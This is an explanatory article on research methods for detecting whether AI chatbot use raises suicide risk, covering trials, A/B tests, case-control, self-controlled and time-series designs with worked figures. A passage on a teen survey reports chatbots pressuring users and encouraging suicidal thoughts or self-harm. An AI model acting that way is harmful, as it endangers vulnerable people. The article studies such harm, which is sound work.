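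Fang and colleagues could have missed a death in their trial. The 981 people who completed it all filled in a survey at the end, so none of them could have died during it. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or took more than 72 hours to return a survey. If one of the other 1,558 had died, the researchers could not have told that person from someone who had lost interest, unless a relative got in touch. The trial therefore doesn't support even the 0.3% limit, which assumes that the researchers would have noticed a death.

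### Two studies of depression

Depression is far more common than suicide, so it is easier to study. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 people. Respondents filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on how often they had experienced each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

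About 10% of respondents used AI daily. Of these, 32% scored 10 or more, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression. Their average score was about one point higher than that of people who never used AI. Higher scores were linked to personal use but not to use for work or school.

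Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causation would explain their results just as well as harm from AI. People who used AI several times a day scored no higher than people who used it once a day, which is weak evidence against harm.

The same group (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) then tried to separate the two in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using survey data in which some people had answered more than once between June 2024 and January 2025. In an emulated trial, researchers plan the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcome they would measure. They then find people in existing data who happened to behave as each group would have, and adjust for the differences between them. The method is common in health research. *Diet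 quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, for example, emulates a trial that would assign Australians over 70 to eat more or less ultra-processed food.

An emulated trial avoids some common mistakes, such as measuring depression and AI use at the same time. But people are not randomly assigned to groups, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the analysis adjusts for confounders.

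In an emulated trial, Perlis and colleagues compared people who used AI at least several times a week with people who used it less or not at all. The change in PHQ-9 score at follow-up was 0.18 points better for the frequent users (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a 2026 trial, gives about 3.3 points as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that matters clinically. The emulated trial is therefore decent evidence that frequent AI use did not make the average American adult noticeably more depressed over the months studied. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that the researchers now think confounding may explain earlier findings like their own.

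A near-zero average effect is much weaker evidence about suicide, because a few people can come to serious harm without changing the average much. Suppose AI makes one frequent user in 1,000 worse by 15 points, enough to take someone from good health to fairly severe depression, and has no effect on the rest. The average score would rise by only 0.015 points. No survey could detect that, but if a tenth of the people harmed died by suicide, the suicide rate among frequent users would double. The confidence interval is so wide that even one user in 25 could have become 15 points worse. If AI also cheered up many other people slightly, the average could improve even as some people became severely depressed.

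Perlis and colleagues used an algorithm called a causal forest to look for subgroups in which the effect differed, and found none. But only 3,109 people returned for follow-up. If 15% of them were frequent users, as in the original sample, that is about 470 people, and a vulnerable group of one in 1,000 would probably have no members among them. The algorithm also can't find a vulnerable group unless the survey measured whatever makes its members vulnerable. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out large effects in a very small number of people.

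Dropout is also a problem, because about 84% of the 19,099 people who started never answered again. At the background rate, roughly one of the 19,099 would die by suicide within six months, and that person's questionnaire would be missing along with nearly 16,000 others. People with severe depression may also be less likely to fill in a survey. Researchers can give more weight to people who returned and resemble those who left, but this cannot account for suicides, because everyone who returned was alive.

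Many of the frequent users had presumably also been using AI for a while before the first survey, so their starting scores may already have reflected some of the harm.

### Measuring something more common than death

Suicidal thoughts are the most obvious substitute for suicide deaths as a trial outcome. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a 2026 review, found that they were the most common suicide-related outcome in the studies it covered. Only one of those studies reported on deaths, and it recorded none. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, but that question contributes at most 3 of the 27 points, so a change in it can easily be missed in the total score.

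The best-known use of this substitute concerns antidepressants. In 2004 the US drug regulator, the FDA, combined 24 trials of nine drugs, as its *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* describes. More than 4,400 young patients had taken either an antidepressant or a placebo for up to four months. About 4% of those on a drug showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. None died by suicide. The FDA ordered manufacturers to put a boxed warning on every antidepressant.

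The comparison was possible because an outcome that affects 2% of people is 200 times as common as one that affects 10 in 100,000. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 people per arm. Because the patients were randomised, their depression cannot explain the difference, whereas depression might explain the survey result for AI. This is good evidence of general causation, at least for suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

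The trials cannot show whether the drugs led to any deaths. If about half of the patients took a drug, the rule of three excludes only a risk above roughly 1 in 700. If antidepressants had caused one suicide for every 5,000 young patients, the trials would most likely still have ended without one. The drugs could also have prevented suicides, for instance if they unsettled some patients in the first weeks but relieved their depression later, after the trials had finished.

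People still disagree about the warning. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* (2019) claims that the warning led to fewer prescriptions and less suicidality but more suicides. *Duty to Warn* (2020) defends it as empirically justified. Both sides could accept the 4% and 2% figures and still disagree about whether the drugs cause more deaths than they prevent, because that depends on how often suicidal thoughts lead to deaths, which the trials did not measure.

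A trial of similar size could test whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts, though a bad result would leave the same argument about deaths.

A trial can also observe more deaths by recruiting people at high risk. *Loss to follow-up in a population-wide brief contact intervention*, a 2022 paper on a French prevention programme, puts the risk of suicide after an attempt at 40 to more than 100 times that of the general population. At those rates, a trial could detect a doubling of suicide risk with about 2,300 to 5,800 people per arm followed for a year.

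At least one randomised trial has detected an effect on suicide deaths. WHO tested a brief programme of support and follow-up contact in a trial of 1,867 people who had attempted suicide. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* reports that only 9% were lost to follow-up after 18 months. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* reports that significantly fewer people died by suicide with the programme than with usual care. But the programme had no overall effect on repeat attempts, which are much more common than deaths, so the researchers would have concluded that it did not work if they had measured only attempts.

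Randomised trials can detect an effect on suicide if the participants are at very high risk and the effect is large. Such a trial would be difficult to run for chatbots, partly because few review boards would let researchers give a suspect chatbot to people who have just attempted suicide. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, a 2010 review, notes that drug trials usually exclude acutely suicidal patients. A chatbot trial in people who are already suicidal could also show only how the chatbot affects them, not whether months of conversation can make someone else suicidal.

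O'Connor and Portzky suggest recording suicidal behaviour in every trial of psychological treatment and pooling the results. Pooling has worked for repeat attempts, but the trials took more than three decades to accumulate. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 36 trials with 9,552 participants and found that brief support reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%.

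Even when pooled, chatbot trials are far too small to detect an effect on suicide. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, another 2026 meta-analysis, found 11 trials with 2,220 participants in total. Even if every participant had ten times the ordinary risk and was followed for a full year, only about two would be expected to die by suicide. Pooling also makes sense only if the trials test similar chatbots, and one built to treat depression may have little in common with a companion app that plays a romantic partner.

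### Couldn't the companies do it?

Technology companies routinely run randomised trials called A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what the users do. If OpenAI assigned 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to each version, each arm would have 12 million people. Over four weeks, each arm would provide the equivalent of following 920,000 people for a year, which is enough to detect a 50% difference in suicides. Detecting a 10% difference in four weeks would take about 215 million people per arm, and ChatGPT has enough users for that too.

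So the company has enough users, but it doesn't know which of them have died. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, show how much a company can measure. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness or dependence, and linked the results to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. They also matched more than 4,000 survey responses to the same identifiers. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, which is another reason to distrust averages. But an inactive account could belong to someone who died, switched to a competitor or forgot a password. To find out which users had died, OpenAI would need legal names and dates of birth, permission to use them, and access to death records in many countries.

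A company could use a substitute outcome here too, such as the signs of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI's classifier flags in about 0.15% of users each week. At that rate, a one-week test with about 1.1 million people per arm could detect a 10% difference. But the classifier can only flag what people write to the chatbot. If one version is warmer, more people may confide in it, which would raise the count even if nobody has become more suicidal. The count would fall if a cold version drove suicidal people away, and that would look like an improvement.

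The length of A/B tests is also a problem. Companies usually run them to choose which version to release, so they have little reason to continue one for a year. If the harm comes from months of withdrawal from friends and family, a test lasting a few weeks will miss most of it, however many people take part. A test that compares two versions would also not detect harm that both cause equally.

Consent is another obstacle. Fang and colleagues' participants agreed to take part, an ethics board approved the study, and every survey ended with information about mental health support. People in an ordinary A/B test often don't know that they are in one. If a company has good reason to think that a version increases the risk of suicide, it can't give that version to millions of people to count the deaths.

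This objection is weaker when the company is testing a fix. Suppose engineers have a version that they hope, but aren't sure, will respond better in a crisis. They could release it to a random half of users first and to the rest a few months later, and nobody would get anything worse than the existing product. If they were confident it would save lives, though, the delay would be hard to defend.

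The objection also does not rule out studying tests that companies have already run. They have assigned many users to different chatbot versions for commercial reasons, and if they kept the records, researchers could in principle check whether more people died in one arm than in the other. This would expose no one to new risk, but someone would still have to match accounts to death certificates.

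## Could comparing people who died with people who did not show an effect?

To detect a 50% rise in suicide risk, a trial would have to follow about 1.57 million people for a year, because almost everyone in it would survive. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who died by suicide (the cases), choose similar people who did not (the controls), and compare how many in each group had used a chatbot. In an invented example, such a study might need only 840 people to detect the same rise.

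| | Used a chatbot | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide | 164 | 256 | 420 |
| Controls | 126 | 294 | 420 |

The odds of exposure are the number of people who used a chatbot divided by the number who did not. The odds are 164 ÷ 256 = 0.64 for the cases and 126 ÷ 294 = 0.43 for the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.5.

The table cannot show the risk of suicide itself. People who died make up half of it only because the researchers picked one control for each case. With four controls per case, the bottom row would have 504 users and 1,176 non-users, and the odds ratio would be the same. Because suicide is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so these figures would mean that users had about 1.5 times the risk of non-users.

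This comparison works only if researchers select the deaths they study without regard to whether the person used a chatbot. If they took their cases from lawsuits against AI companies, every case would be a chatbot user and the odds ratio would be infinite, regardless of whether chatbots affect the risk of death.

### Eight cases of a rare cancer

A case-control study can sometimes succeed with very few cases. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to try to prevent miscarriage. Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw seven young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Before 1966, the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50.

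Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, added an eighth case from elsewhere and compared each patient with four women without the cancer who were born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all 40 mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES, and none of the 32 control mothers had, as Sestili recounts in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*.

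In seven of the eight groups of five, the patient's mother was the only one who had taken DES. If DES made no difference, the chance that the exposed mother was the patient's would be 1 in 5 for each group, or 1 in 78,125 for all seven. The odds ratio can't be calculated directly because no control was exposed, which makes the denominator zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each cell of the table, which gives an odds ratio of 325 with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 8,800. Eight cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, but even an odds ratio of 12 is large.

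The difficult pregnancies, rather than DES, might still have caused the cancer. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, and doctors prescribed DES for those problems. However, some control mothers had bled or miscarried too, without taking DES, and their daughters were healthy. A second study confirmed the result, and in 1971 the FDA banned the use of DES in pregnancy.

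DES was an easy case. Only about 5% of pregnant women in the United States took it in that period, according to the review *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, so seven exposed mothers out of eight stood out. The cancer was also almost unknown in unexposed young women. By contrast, OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) cites a Pew survey which found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots. If researchers picked eight American teenagers who had died by suicide and found that seven had used a chatbot, that would be very weak evidence of a link, because chance alone would produce seven or more about 15% of the time.

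Still, only about 1 in 750 daughters exposed to DES developed the cancer, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report. An exposure can therefore be a proven cause of harm even when it harms very few of the people exposed.

### How many deaths would researchers need?

The formula for trials also works here, with the shares of controls and cases who were exposed as the two proportions. If 30% of controls are exposed and the true odds ratio is 1.5, then 39.1% of cases will be exposed.

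n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.391 × 0.609) ÷ 0.0913² ≈ 420

The table shows how many cases a study would need for 80% power, with the same number of controls.

| True odds ratio | 30% of controls exposed | 10% exposed | 1% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8,100 | 18,500 | 167,000 |
| 1.5 | 420 | 910 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 800 |

The first column corresponds to daily chatbot use among US teenagers, which Pew put at about 3 in 10. The last column corresponds to much heavier emotional use. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19.2% of young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice and that 5.8% of those do so daily or almost daily, or about 1% of all young Americans.

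The Dutch province of Noord-Brabant has 365 suicides a year, so collecting 420 cases there would take 14 months, and collecting 8,000 would take 22 years. Controls are much easier to find than cases, so researchers often recruit several for each case. Using four controls per case would reduce the number of cases needed from 420 to about 270, or from 8,000 to about 5,600.

If ordinary daily use has a moderately large effect, a single region would therefore have more than enough deaths for a study to detect it. A study of heavy companion use would probably need deaths from a whole country, unless such use at least triples the risk.

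### What counts as exposure?

DES was a single drug, and a mother had either taken it or not. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers need to record at least which AI tools people use, how much, for what purpose and how dependent they are on them. Even "daily use of one chatbot" isn't a single exposure, because the chatbot adapts to each user and the company updates the model between measurements.

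Defining chatbot use too broadly can hide a real effect. Suppose that 30% of people use chatbots and 1% of people use them heavily as companions. Suppose also that heavy companion use triples the risk of suicide and all other use is harmless. A study that compared heavy companion users with everyone else would need about 800 cases. A study that recorded only whether someone used a chatbot would need nearly 18,000, because harmless users would outnumber heavy ones by 29 to 1 and the odds ratio would be only 1.07. A smaller study would probably miss the effect and be reported as reassuring.

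Estimates of chatbot use can also depend on small differences in question wording. Pew found that about 30% of teenagers use chatbots daily. In a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, 11.4% used one every day or nearly every day, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. The share who had ever used one was similar in both surveys. The Florida Atlantic questions referred to "conversational" chatbots, which some teenagers may have taken to mean companions rather than homework helpers.

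A narrower definition of exposure can produce an apparent effect where there is none, most obviously if exposure means having talked to a chatbot about suicide. Suppose again that chatbots have no effect, and that one in ten ChatGPT users who die by suicide tell it about their suicidal thoughts in their last week. OpenAI flags such conversations among 0.15% of users in a given week. The odds ratio would be about 74, but only because suicidal people are more likely to talk about suicide.

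A third approach is to define exposure by what the chatbot does. In the survey of 3,466 teenagers, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked about 13 kinds of harmful encounter, and 47.1% of respondents reported at least one. About 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. The 13.0% who said chatbots encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts come from this survey, and Nagata and colleagues add that 14.7% said chatbots encouraged them to self-harm. Thirteen-year-olds reported more of these encounters than older teenagers.

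It isn't clear whether these are percentages of chatbot users or of all teenagers surveyed. The university's announcement describes the 47.1% both ways, while Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, takes it to mean users. Only 60.2% of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so if the 13.0% is a share of users, about 8% of all teenagers surveyed reported that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. To detect an odds ratio of 1.5, a study would need about 730 cases if 13% of controls are exposed, but 1,130 if 8% are.

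Boys reported more harm than girls on many measures, and heterosexual teenagers reported more than others. The researchers call this counterintuitive because earlier studies found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Some teenagers may have chosen alarming answers as a joke, a common problem in surveys of school-age children that can badly distort estimates of uncommon experiences.

Even if every answer is accurate, the survey measures only exposure, because it did not compare suicide attempts among teenagers who had these encounters with attempts among those who had not. Researchers studying deaths also could not ask the survey's questions of the people who died, so they would have to judge the chat logs themselves.

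Model version is perhaps the most promising definition of exposure. Most people use whichever version the company is offering at the time, so the version a person in crisis uses has little to do with the crisis. Comparing versions among people who had all confided in a chatbot would largely avoid the question of why they turned to one. Like an A/B test, though, this comparison would miss harm that every version causes.

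### Finding out what someone did

Relatives are the traditional source of information about someone who has died, but chatbot use is easy to hide. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026), 63% of Americans aged 12 to 21 who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told no one that they do. Relatives in the position of Sophie Rottenberg's parents would honestly tell an interviewer that they knew of no such conversations.

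If relatives know equally little about chatbot use among the cases and the controls, the study will usually underestimate the odds ratio. For example, if relatives in both groups know about only 40% of the users, a true odds ratio of 1.5 would look like 1.4.

Unequal knowledge of chatbot use is a worse problem, because families search phones and laptops for an explanation after a suicide, and the family of a living control has no reason to. Suppose chatbots have no effect and 30% of each group used one, but relatives know of this use for 80% of the users who died and only 40% of the living users. Researchers would count 24% of the cases and 12% of the controls as users, and the resulting odds ratio of 2.3 would come entirely from the difference in searching.

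Records made before the death avoid this problem. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* tracked chatbot use through what young people typed on their own devices, and found that they sought emotional support fairly rarely. The study did not measure outcomes. At the world suicide rate, researchers would have to monitor about 4 million devices for a year to include 420 suicides.

Company logs are the most detailed source, with the exact time and wording of every message the user hasn't deleted. But they contain no non-users, and Parikh and colleagues compare research based only on such logs to studying smoking with data from people who buy cigarettes. Someone missing from OpenAI's records may still have used Character.AI every night, so a study would need logs from several competing companies. It would also need a link between those logs and death records, which none of the companies has.

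Clinicians could help by asking patients about chatbots before anyone knows which patients will die. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests questions for this purpose, including whether a patient has talked to an AI about suicide or turned to one in a crisis. Answers already in a medical file could not be influenced by a later death, but they would exist only for people who see a clinician and are willing to answer.

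### The psychological autopsy

Suicide researchers have an established method for gathering information after a death, called a psychological autopsy. Trained interviewers ask relatives and friends of the person who died a fixed set of questions about illness, treatment, relationships and recent events, and check the answers against medical and other records. A group in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help a coroner classify unclear deaths.

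To turn this into a case-control study, researchers match each person who died with a living person of the same age and sex from the same area. Ideally they interview the living person's relatives rather than the person, so that information about both comes from the same kind of source. Some studies instead use people who died suddenly in other ways, such as in road accidents, as the comparison group, because their families are grieving too.

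For chatbots, interviewers would also need to examine the accounts and devices of both groups in the same way, which would remove much of the bias from families' searches. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, point out that users can download their transcripts from their accounts, so living controls could supply the same record that families supply for the dead. But a living person can refuse, or delete embarrassing conversations first. If the controls who confide in chatbots are the most likely to refuse, the study will underestimate chatbot use among the living and make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

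Interviewers and relatives also know who died, which can bias their accounts. A mother who believes that ChatGPT killed her son will recall his last months differently from a mother whose son is alive. Counting hours of use from device records is less prone to this bias than asking her whether he "relied on" a chatbot.

Interviewing the families of 420 people who died and 420 controls would be a large but feasible project. Interviewing 16,000 families would not be.

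### Choosing the controls

The choice of controls can completely change the answer. In the invented figures below, 40% of the people who died by suicide had used a chatbot for emotional support in their last month.

| Controls | Share of controls who used a chatbot for support | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 10% | 6.0 |
| People with the same diagnosis, such as depression | 25% | 2.0 |
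| People who survived a suicide attempt | 40% | 1.0 |

These figures fit at least two opposite accounts of what chatbots do.

In one scenario, chatbots have no effect. Depressed people use them for support more than others do, and their use increases as they become suicidal. The odds ratio of 1.0 is then correct, and confounding and reverse causation produce the other two odds ratios. Matching on a diagnosis doesn't fully remove the bias, because two people with depression can differ greatly in how close they are to suicide that month.

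In the other scenario, chatbots double the risk that a depressed person attempts suicide but don't change the chance that an attempt is fatal. The estimate of 2.0 is then correct. Comparing people who died with people who survived an attempt misses the whole effect, because chatbots led the survivors to attempt suicide too.

General population controls can also hide an effect for reasons unrelated to mental health. Parikh and colleagues report a survey in which 73% of US adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Where suicide is more common among less educated people, those who died will tend to come from groups that use AI less. Researchers who know about this problem can match on education.

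People who survive a suicide attempt may be more useful as cases than as controls. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so a hospital could recruit survivors faster. Survivors can also describe their own chatbot use and share their logs. Comparing them with patients who have the same diagnosis but have not attempted suicide would show whether chatbot use affects attempts, but not whether it affects deaths.

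The main difficulty remains that suicidal people may seek out chatbots, and nobody knows how often they do. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes even the rate at which people intend to do so as unknown. Researchers could partly address this by counting only chatbot use from more than three months before the death, because a crisis in the final weeks cannot have caused that earlier use. Sewell Setzer would still count as exposed, because according to the complaint he had been using Character.AI for ten months. But this approach would miss any harm a chatbot does within days, and a depression that began a year earlier could still explain both the use and the death.

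### Comparing a person with themselves

Researchers can also use the same person at a different time as the control. Suppose a woman called Ana used a companion app for a year before she died by suicide. Her log and hospital records together cover 52 weeks.

| Weeks | Use of the app | Emergency visits for suicidal crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Light | None |
| 20–25 | Heavy | One, in week 22 |
| 26–46 | Light | One, in week 35 |
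| 47–52 | Heavy | One, in week 50 |

In a case-crossover study, researchers compare a person's exposure just before the event with the same person's exposure in an earlier period. Ana used the app heavily in week 52, the last week of her life, but lightly in week 40, so she counts towards an effect. One person is not enough evidence, so researchers combine many. If 60 people used the app heavily only in their last week, and 30 only in the earlier week, the odds ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2. People who used it heavily in both weeks, or in neither, do not affect the result. Detecting a true odds ratio of 2 takes about 70 people whose use differed between the two weeks.

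The result depends on which weeks are compared. If the researchers had compared week 52 with week 48, Ana would have been a heavy user in both and dropped out of the calculation. If users develop a crisis over weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes, the harm may already have begun by a recent comparison week. Choosing a much earlier week creates a different problem. Chatbot use has been growing quickly, so almost anyone is more likely to be a heavy user in their latest week than in a week a year earlier, whether or not they are about to die. Researchers can estimate this trend from living people and adjust for it. If heavy use only in the later week is 1.3 times as common among them as heavy use only in the earlier week, the odds ratio of 2 becomes 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5.

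In a self-controlled case series, researchers divide a person's whole log into exposed and unexposed periods and compare how often the event happens in each. Ana, for example, had two emergency visits in 12 weeks of heavy use and one in 40 weeks of light use.

(2 ÷ 12) ÷ (1 ÷ 40) ≈ 6.7

Her crises were 6.7 times as frequent during heavy use, but with three visits this could easily be chance. A real study would pool hundreds of people. The standard form of the method suits events that people survive, because it assumes that the event neither ends the observation nor changes later exposure. Death violates both assumptions. Versions exist for fatal events, but they need additional assumptions about how much the person would have used the app if they had lived.

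Both designs remove confounding by anything about Ana that stayed the same during the year, such as her genes, childhood, personality or a long-standing illness, even if nobody measured it or knew about it. This is a great advantage over ordinary case-control studies, in which researchers can match only on what they have recorded.

Neither design controls for changes in a person's life during the study period. Suppose Ana lost her job in week 46. Desperation might have led both to her long conversations with the app and to her death, and the log would look the same as if the app had made her worse. For many users, distress probably comes before heavy use, so a raised odds ratio from a self-controlled study would be weak evidence of harm on its own.

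Researchers could learn more by looking at what else Ana did on her phone. If she also spent many more hours in her last weeks on videos, web searches and messages to friends, her heavy chatbot use may just be a sign of sleepless nights. If only chatbot use rose across hundreds of people, that would be more suspicious, although people may also turn to a chatbot when they want to talk about suicide.

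Self-controlled designs also miss slow harm. Someone who talked to a companion app every night for ten months and gradually stopped seeing friends would have no unexposed weeks to compare with their last week.

### What researchers have studied so far

A limited search of medical databases, preprints and news up to December 2026 found no case-control, cohort or registry study of chatbot use and suicide or self-harm. In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues at the US crisis service Crisis Text Line similarly concluded that no one had followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

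The closest study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares what people wrote on Reddit. The researchers identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum for users of Replika, a companion app. They collected all of these people's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants.

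The researchers matched Replika users with other people who, judging by their earlier posts and activity, were about as likely to start using it. They then compared the change over time in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if suicidal language rose by 5 points among Replika users and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 3 points. Language about suicidal thoughts, depression and loneliness rose more among the Replika users. So did expressions of grief and attention to relationships. The researchers consider the results mixed.

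This is better evidence than a survey taken at a single moment, since it allows for differences that already existed a year earlier. But as with Ana, a crisis that began at the same time could explain the change. A person's first post in a forum is not their first use of the app, so the "before" year probably includes months of exposure. People who join a forum where others discuss their feelings may also start to write more openly about their own. The study does not measure attempts or deaths, and a person who died would have stopped posting.

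*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* comes closer to clinical outcomes but covers only 28 patients in Nigeria. Three of them said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. Despite the word "cohort" in the title, the study is an audit of patients' own accounts and does not compare users with non-users.

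Zuromski and colleagues propose a study that could at least establish whether suicidal thoughts intensify before or after chatbot conversations. Researchers would recruit teenagers at high risk, for example from a psychiatric ward, and survey them briefly several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support, including chatbots. With the teenagers' permission, they would match the answers to timestamped chat transcripts. If suicidal thoughts usually intensified before a conversation and eased after it, that would suggest the teenagers were seeking help and getting some. If the thoughts usually intensified afterwards, and more so after some kinds of reply than others, the case for harm would be much stronger. A few hundred participants might be enough to show such a pattern, because suicidal thoughts are common enough among these teenagers to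 measure from day to day.

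## Would an effect show up in national suicide statistics?

Most rich countries already count their suicides, so researchers can look for an effect of chatbots without recruiting anyone. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 48,824 suicides in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise a little as investigators finish the slower cases. Chatbots could be causing more than a thousand extra deaths a year that would go unnoticed in these totals.

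### How many extra deaths could go unnoticed?

The 2024 total averages about 4,070 suicides a month. Even if the underlying risk never changed, chance would make some months higher than others. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of the count, and 95% of months should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average.

1.96 × √4,070 ≈ 125 deaths, or 3%

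A month with 100 extra deaths would therefore look ordinary. Combining months makes extra deaths easier to detect, because chance variation grows more slowly than the number of deaths. Over a whole year, the margin is about 430 deaths, or 0.9%.

Chance is the smaller part of the problem, though. About 133 Americans die by suicide on an average day, so one extra day in a month adds more deaths than the chance margin. Researchers can correct for the length of a month, and fairly well for the season. The long-term trend is much harder to correct for, because they have to forecast how many people would have died if nothing new had happened. A recent study of the 988 crisis line, discussed below, forecast 39,901 suicides among young Americans over two and a half years, give or take 977. That margin is 2.4%, compared with about 1% from chance alone. Applied to all ages, 2.4% is nearly 1,200 deaths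 a year.

About 1,200 extra suicides a year could go undetected in the United States even with a good forecast, and more with a bad one. Whether chatbots could cause that many depends on how many at-risk people use them and how much that use raises their risk.

extra deaths = deaths expected anyway × share of them among exposed people × (relative risk − 1)

| Share of expected deaths among exposed people | Relative risk | Extra US deaths a year | Rise in the national total |
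|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1,460 | 3% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 490 | 1% |
| 1% | 2 | 490 | 1% |
| 1% | 3 | 980 | 2% |
| 1% | 5 | 1,950 | 4% |

If heavy users of companion apps make up 1% of people who die by suicide, that use could triple their risk without visibly changing the national total.

Looking only at teenagers makes an effect easier to see because a larger share of them use chatbots, but harder to see because far fewer of them die by suicide. In late 2017, about 150 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month. Chance can move that number by 24, or 16%, in either direction.

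### Looking for a break in the trend

The standard way to look for an effect in such data is an interrupted time series. Researchers take the monthly counts from before some event, work out the trend and the seasonal pattern, and check whether the counts afterwards depart from them. A typical model is

log(expected rate in month t) = a + b × t + season + c × after + d × months since the event

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The first three terms describe what would have happened anyway. The number c measures a sudden jump, and d measures a change in the slope.

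The method suits an exposure that reaches many people at once. Chatbot use has grown over several years, so most of any effect would appear in the slope of the suicide trend, where it is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years. Some changes in exposure are more sudden, such as when a company replaces one model version with another. Character.AI also announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s from late November. If those chats had been causing deaths, suicides should have dropped among 17-year-olds but not among 19-year-olds. But there are few suicides at those ages, and only some are among Character.AI users, so the drop would have to be large to be noticeable.

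A second approach is to compare groups with different uptake, such as 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds. A recession or a pandemic affects many groups, so a rise confined to the group that uses chatbots most would be stronger evidence of a chatbot effect than a general rise. The comparison assumes that the groups would otherwise have had similar trends in suicide rates, which is often false for groups far apart in age. According to KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), the US suicide rate rose by 17% between 2014 and 2024 among people aged 18 to 25 but was stable or fell somewhat among people aged 45 to 64, and part of that divergence occurred before ChatGPT was released.

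Even when a high-uptake group does worse, the extra deaths may not be among the people exposed. Assuming they are is the ecological fallacy. In the invented example below, two regions each have a million people, and both used to have 12 suicides per 100,000.

| | Users | Suicides per 100,000 users | Non-users | Suicides per 100,000 non-users | Suicides per 100,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
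| High-uptake region | 600,000 | 12 | 400,000 | 22 | 16 |
| Low-uptake region | 200,000 | 8 | 800,000 | 13 | 12 |

The region where more people use chatbots now has the higher suicide rate, yet in both regions users have a lower suicide rate than non-users. Perhaps a factory closed in the region with more users, and its former workers rarely use chatbots. Someone who saw only the last column would probably blame chatbots for the higher rate.

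### "13 Reasons Why"

The best-known recent use of these methods concerns "13 Reasons Why", a Netflix drama series about a schoolgirl's suicide. Netflix released all 13 episodes on 31 March 2017, and prevention groups feared contagion, in which one suicide, real or fictional, leads to others. An effect would have been much easier to detect than one from chatbots, because a large young audience started watching within days of a known date.

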